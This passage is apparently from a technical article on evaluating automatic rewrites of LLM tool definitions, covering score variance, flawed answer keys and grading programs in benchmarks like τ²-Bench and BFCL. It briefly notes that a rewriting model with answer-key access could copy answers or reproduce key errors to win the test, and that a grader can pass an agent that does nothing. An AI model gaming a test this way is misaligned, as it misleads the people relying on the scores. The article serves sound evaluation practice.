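A new definition can look better but change nothing, or it can fix one tool and break another. A team can build its own test around the three checks that SPRING-5 includes on its own results: whether a correct definition solves the tasks, how much scores vary when nothing has changed, and which tasks the model can already do.

1. **Collect cases with known answers.** Keep the test cases separate from the records used for the repair. Otherwise the rewriting model can copy answers into the definition, and the test will reward it.

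2. **Confirm that a correct definition solves the task.** Write the best definition you can by hand for a few tools and run the cases. If the model still fails, the fault lies in the tool, the application, the answer key or the model, and no rewrite will fix it. SPRING-5's author applied this check to an earlier benchmark and abandoned a planned comparison as a result. Even with perfect definitions, the model had completed only 51 of 60 tasks, and one automatic method appeared to do better than the correct text.

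3. **Run the old definition several times.** When SPRING-5 tested a tool twice with identical text, the ratio between the two costs fell between 0.64 and 1.56 in 95% of comparisons for Luna. A repair that seems to cut one tool's cost by a third may therefore have done nothing. About one comparison in eight showed a saving of 10% or more by chance alone. Averages over many tools vary less, but even with 20 tools, SPRING-5 can't separate the methods that closed between 1% and 13% of the gap.

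4. **Set aside the cases that the model already solves.** They can't improve, so including them hides any gain on the rest. They can still get worse, so keep them as a separate check for new faults.

5. **Compare completed tasks.** The number of calls can rise without much benefit. When Wang and Sang fixed a mismatched parser on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the number of calls that ran went from 0 to 636, but the number of solved tasks only went from 7 to 10.

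6. **Load the neighbouring tools too.** One automatic rewrite in SPRING-5 correctly added that users need authorisation to search a region. When other tools were loaded, Luna sometimes responded by calling a similar tool named `capability_probe`. This happened in 27 of about 1,600 calls with automatically repaired definitions, and never in 2,064 runs with the original faulty definitions or the handwritten correct ones.

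For the third step, the team should measure normal variation on the tools it plans to repair. Estimating it from the tools a study left unedited can give a misleading result. SPRING-5 did this at first and found that, for Sol, identical text never produced a false saving of 10% or more, whereas repeated runs on all 20 tools gave a rate of 9.2%. The first estimate was too low because the repair methods had mostly left alone the tools whose scores were stable.

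### Check the scoring too

A test's accuracy also depends on the program that grades the answers. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 results from four well-known tests of tool use. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it scores | Results reviewed | Verdicts the experts rejected |
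|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Compares the database and checks the reply | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A model checks the answer for expected claims | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Compares calls and the final state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the run | 95 | 30.5% |

In one τ²-Bench case, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scoring program failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another case, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a person without processing the return. The program passed this because the database hadn't changed and nothing in its rules required the return.

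Both kinds of error can distort a test of a repaired definition. If the answer key is wrong, an automatic method with access to it may learn to reproduce the mistake. If the scoring program rewards an agent for doing nothing, a definition that discourages calls could look like an improvement.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and set-up. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent behaved differently from run to run, and the judging model wrote new criteria for each task every time, so the study can't show how much of the variation came from each. With that much variation, two single runs of the same system would differ by more than 15 points about one time in 20. Averaging five runs of each version would reduce that threshold to about 7 points. Many of the reported gains from better definitions are smaller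 than 15 points, so comparing a single run before a change with a single run after it gives only weak evidence that the change helped.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, as a remedy. A program first checks facts, such as whether a record changed, and a model judges only qualities like the clarity of the reply. Experts agreed with 95.5% of the benchmark's verdicts and found the rest too strict. The tasks and most of the models differed from those in the audit, so the comparison isn't exact. The approach suits data retrieval well because a program can compare the returned values with known ones.

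SPRING-5 reports similar problems from a trial of the repair methods on 20 functions from BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The answer key for one function, `add_postgres_server`, requires a `nickname` argument that the schema doesn't declare. Users gave the nickname in seven of the eight test requests, and neither Luna nor Sol got any of them right. The original share-price tool had the same fault with `start` and `end`. None of SPRING-5's repair methods could have fixed this fault, because they weren't allowed to add parameters. A developer who controls the tool could fix it by adding one line to the schema.

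The author's scoring program also had a fault. It marked the number 2019 wrong when the answer key contained "2019" as text, even where the schema asked for a number. Correcting this raised the score of the original definitions from 55.1% to 59.1%, a larger change than the 3.4 points the best repair method gained on the same requests. A team should read a sample of both passes and failures by hand before it trusts a small gain.

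### Do stronger models make repairs unnecessary?

Sol solved four of SPRING-5's 20 tools at close to the ideal cost despite their faulty definitions. With Luna, the same four tools had cost between 4 and 18.3 times the ideal. The author argues that such faults remain in real systems and only become impossible to measure. That is true for a company that also runs cheaper models, but a team that uses only Sol would gain little from repairing those four definitions and could spend the time on others.

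The other 16 tools still caused errors. With the faulty definitions, Sol gave wrong answers in 303 of 664 runs, or 46%, compared with 60% for Luna. On eight tools chosen because their faulty definitions caused many wrong answers, the single rewrite closed 25.5% of Sol's gap, so automatic repair can still help a stronger model. Sol ran at medium reasoning effort and might have solved more at a higher setting.

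A stronger model can work out a rule that follows from common practice or the rest of the definition, but not an arbitrary one that appears only in the code, unless a tool result reveals it. The BFCL requests illustrate both cases. Sol answered 62% of them correctly from the original definitions, and Luna also got 94.5% of those right, so those requests left almost nothing to repair. Both models failed another 121. In 78 of these, they wrote the same wrong call, which suggests that the definition misled them in the same way.

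The most common cause, behind 50 of the 121 requests, was a contradiction in the definition. In a music search, for example, the schema requires `year` to be an integer, but under the description the model should send "dontcare" if any year will do, so no model can follow both. Leaving the parameter out would have worked, but that option isn't in the description. A developer could find this fault by reading the definition, before any call fails. Rewriting the description could not have fixed another 49 of the requests, for instance because the request gave a date without a year and the year in the key was 2023.

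Repairs seem to do little for strong models when a benchmark includes many cases the models already solve. Guo and colleagues used Trace-Free+ to rewrite the definitions in an earlier version of BFCL. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 91.2% to 91.6% on one part and from 85.0% to 86.4% on another. The model already handled most of the requests, so larger gains on a few badly described tools might barely show in these averages.

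Training a model to use tools doesn't remove the need for good definitions. Guo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on one collection of tools and tested it on RestBench, whose tools were unfamiliar to it. Training alone raised its success rate from 54.1% to 55.0%, while better descriptions without training raised it to 62.1%.

A good definition can also make a tool look easier than it is. SPRING-5 tested seven tools from τ-bench with their original definitions, and the model solved the tasks for all seven with the ideal number of calls. SPRING-5 then deleted the warning that order numbers begin with "#", and its example, from the order-lookup tool's definition, and the number of calls rose to 17.4 times the ideal. A team that wants to shorten a definition because its model no longer seems to need some detail should first test the model without it.
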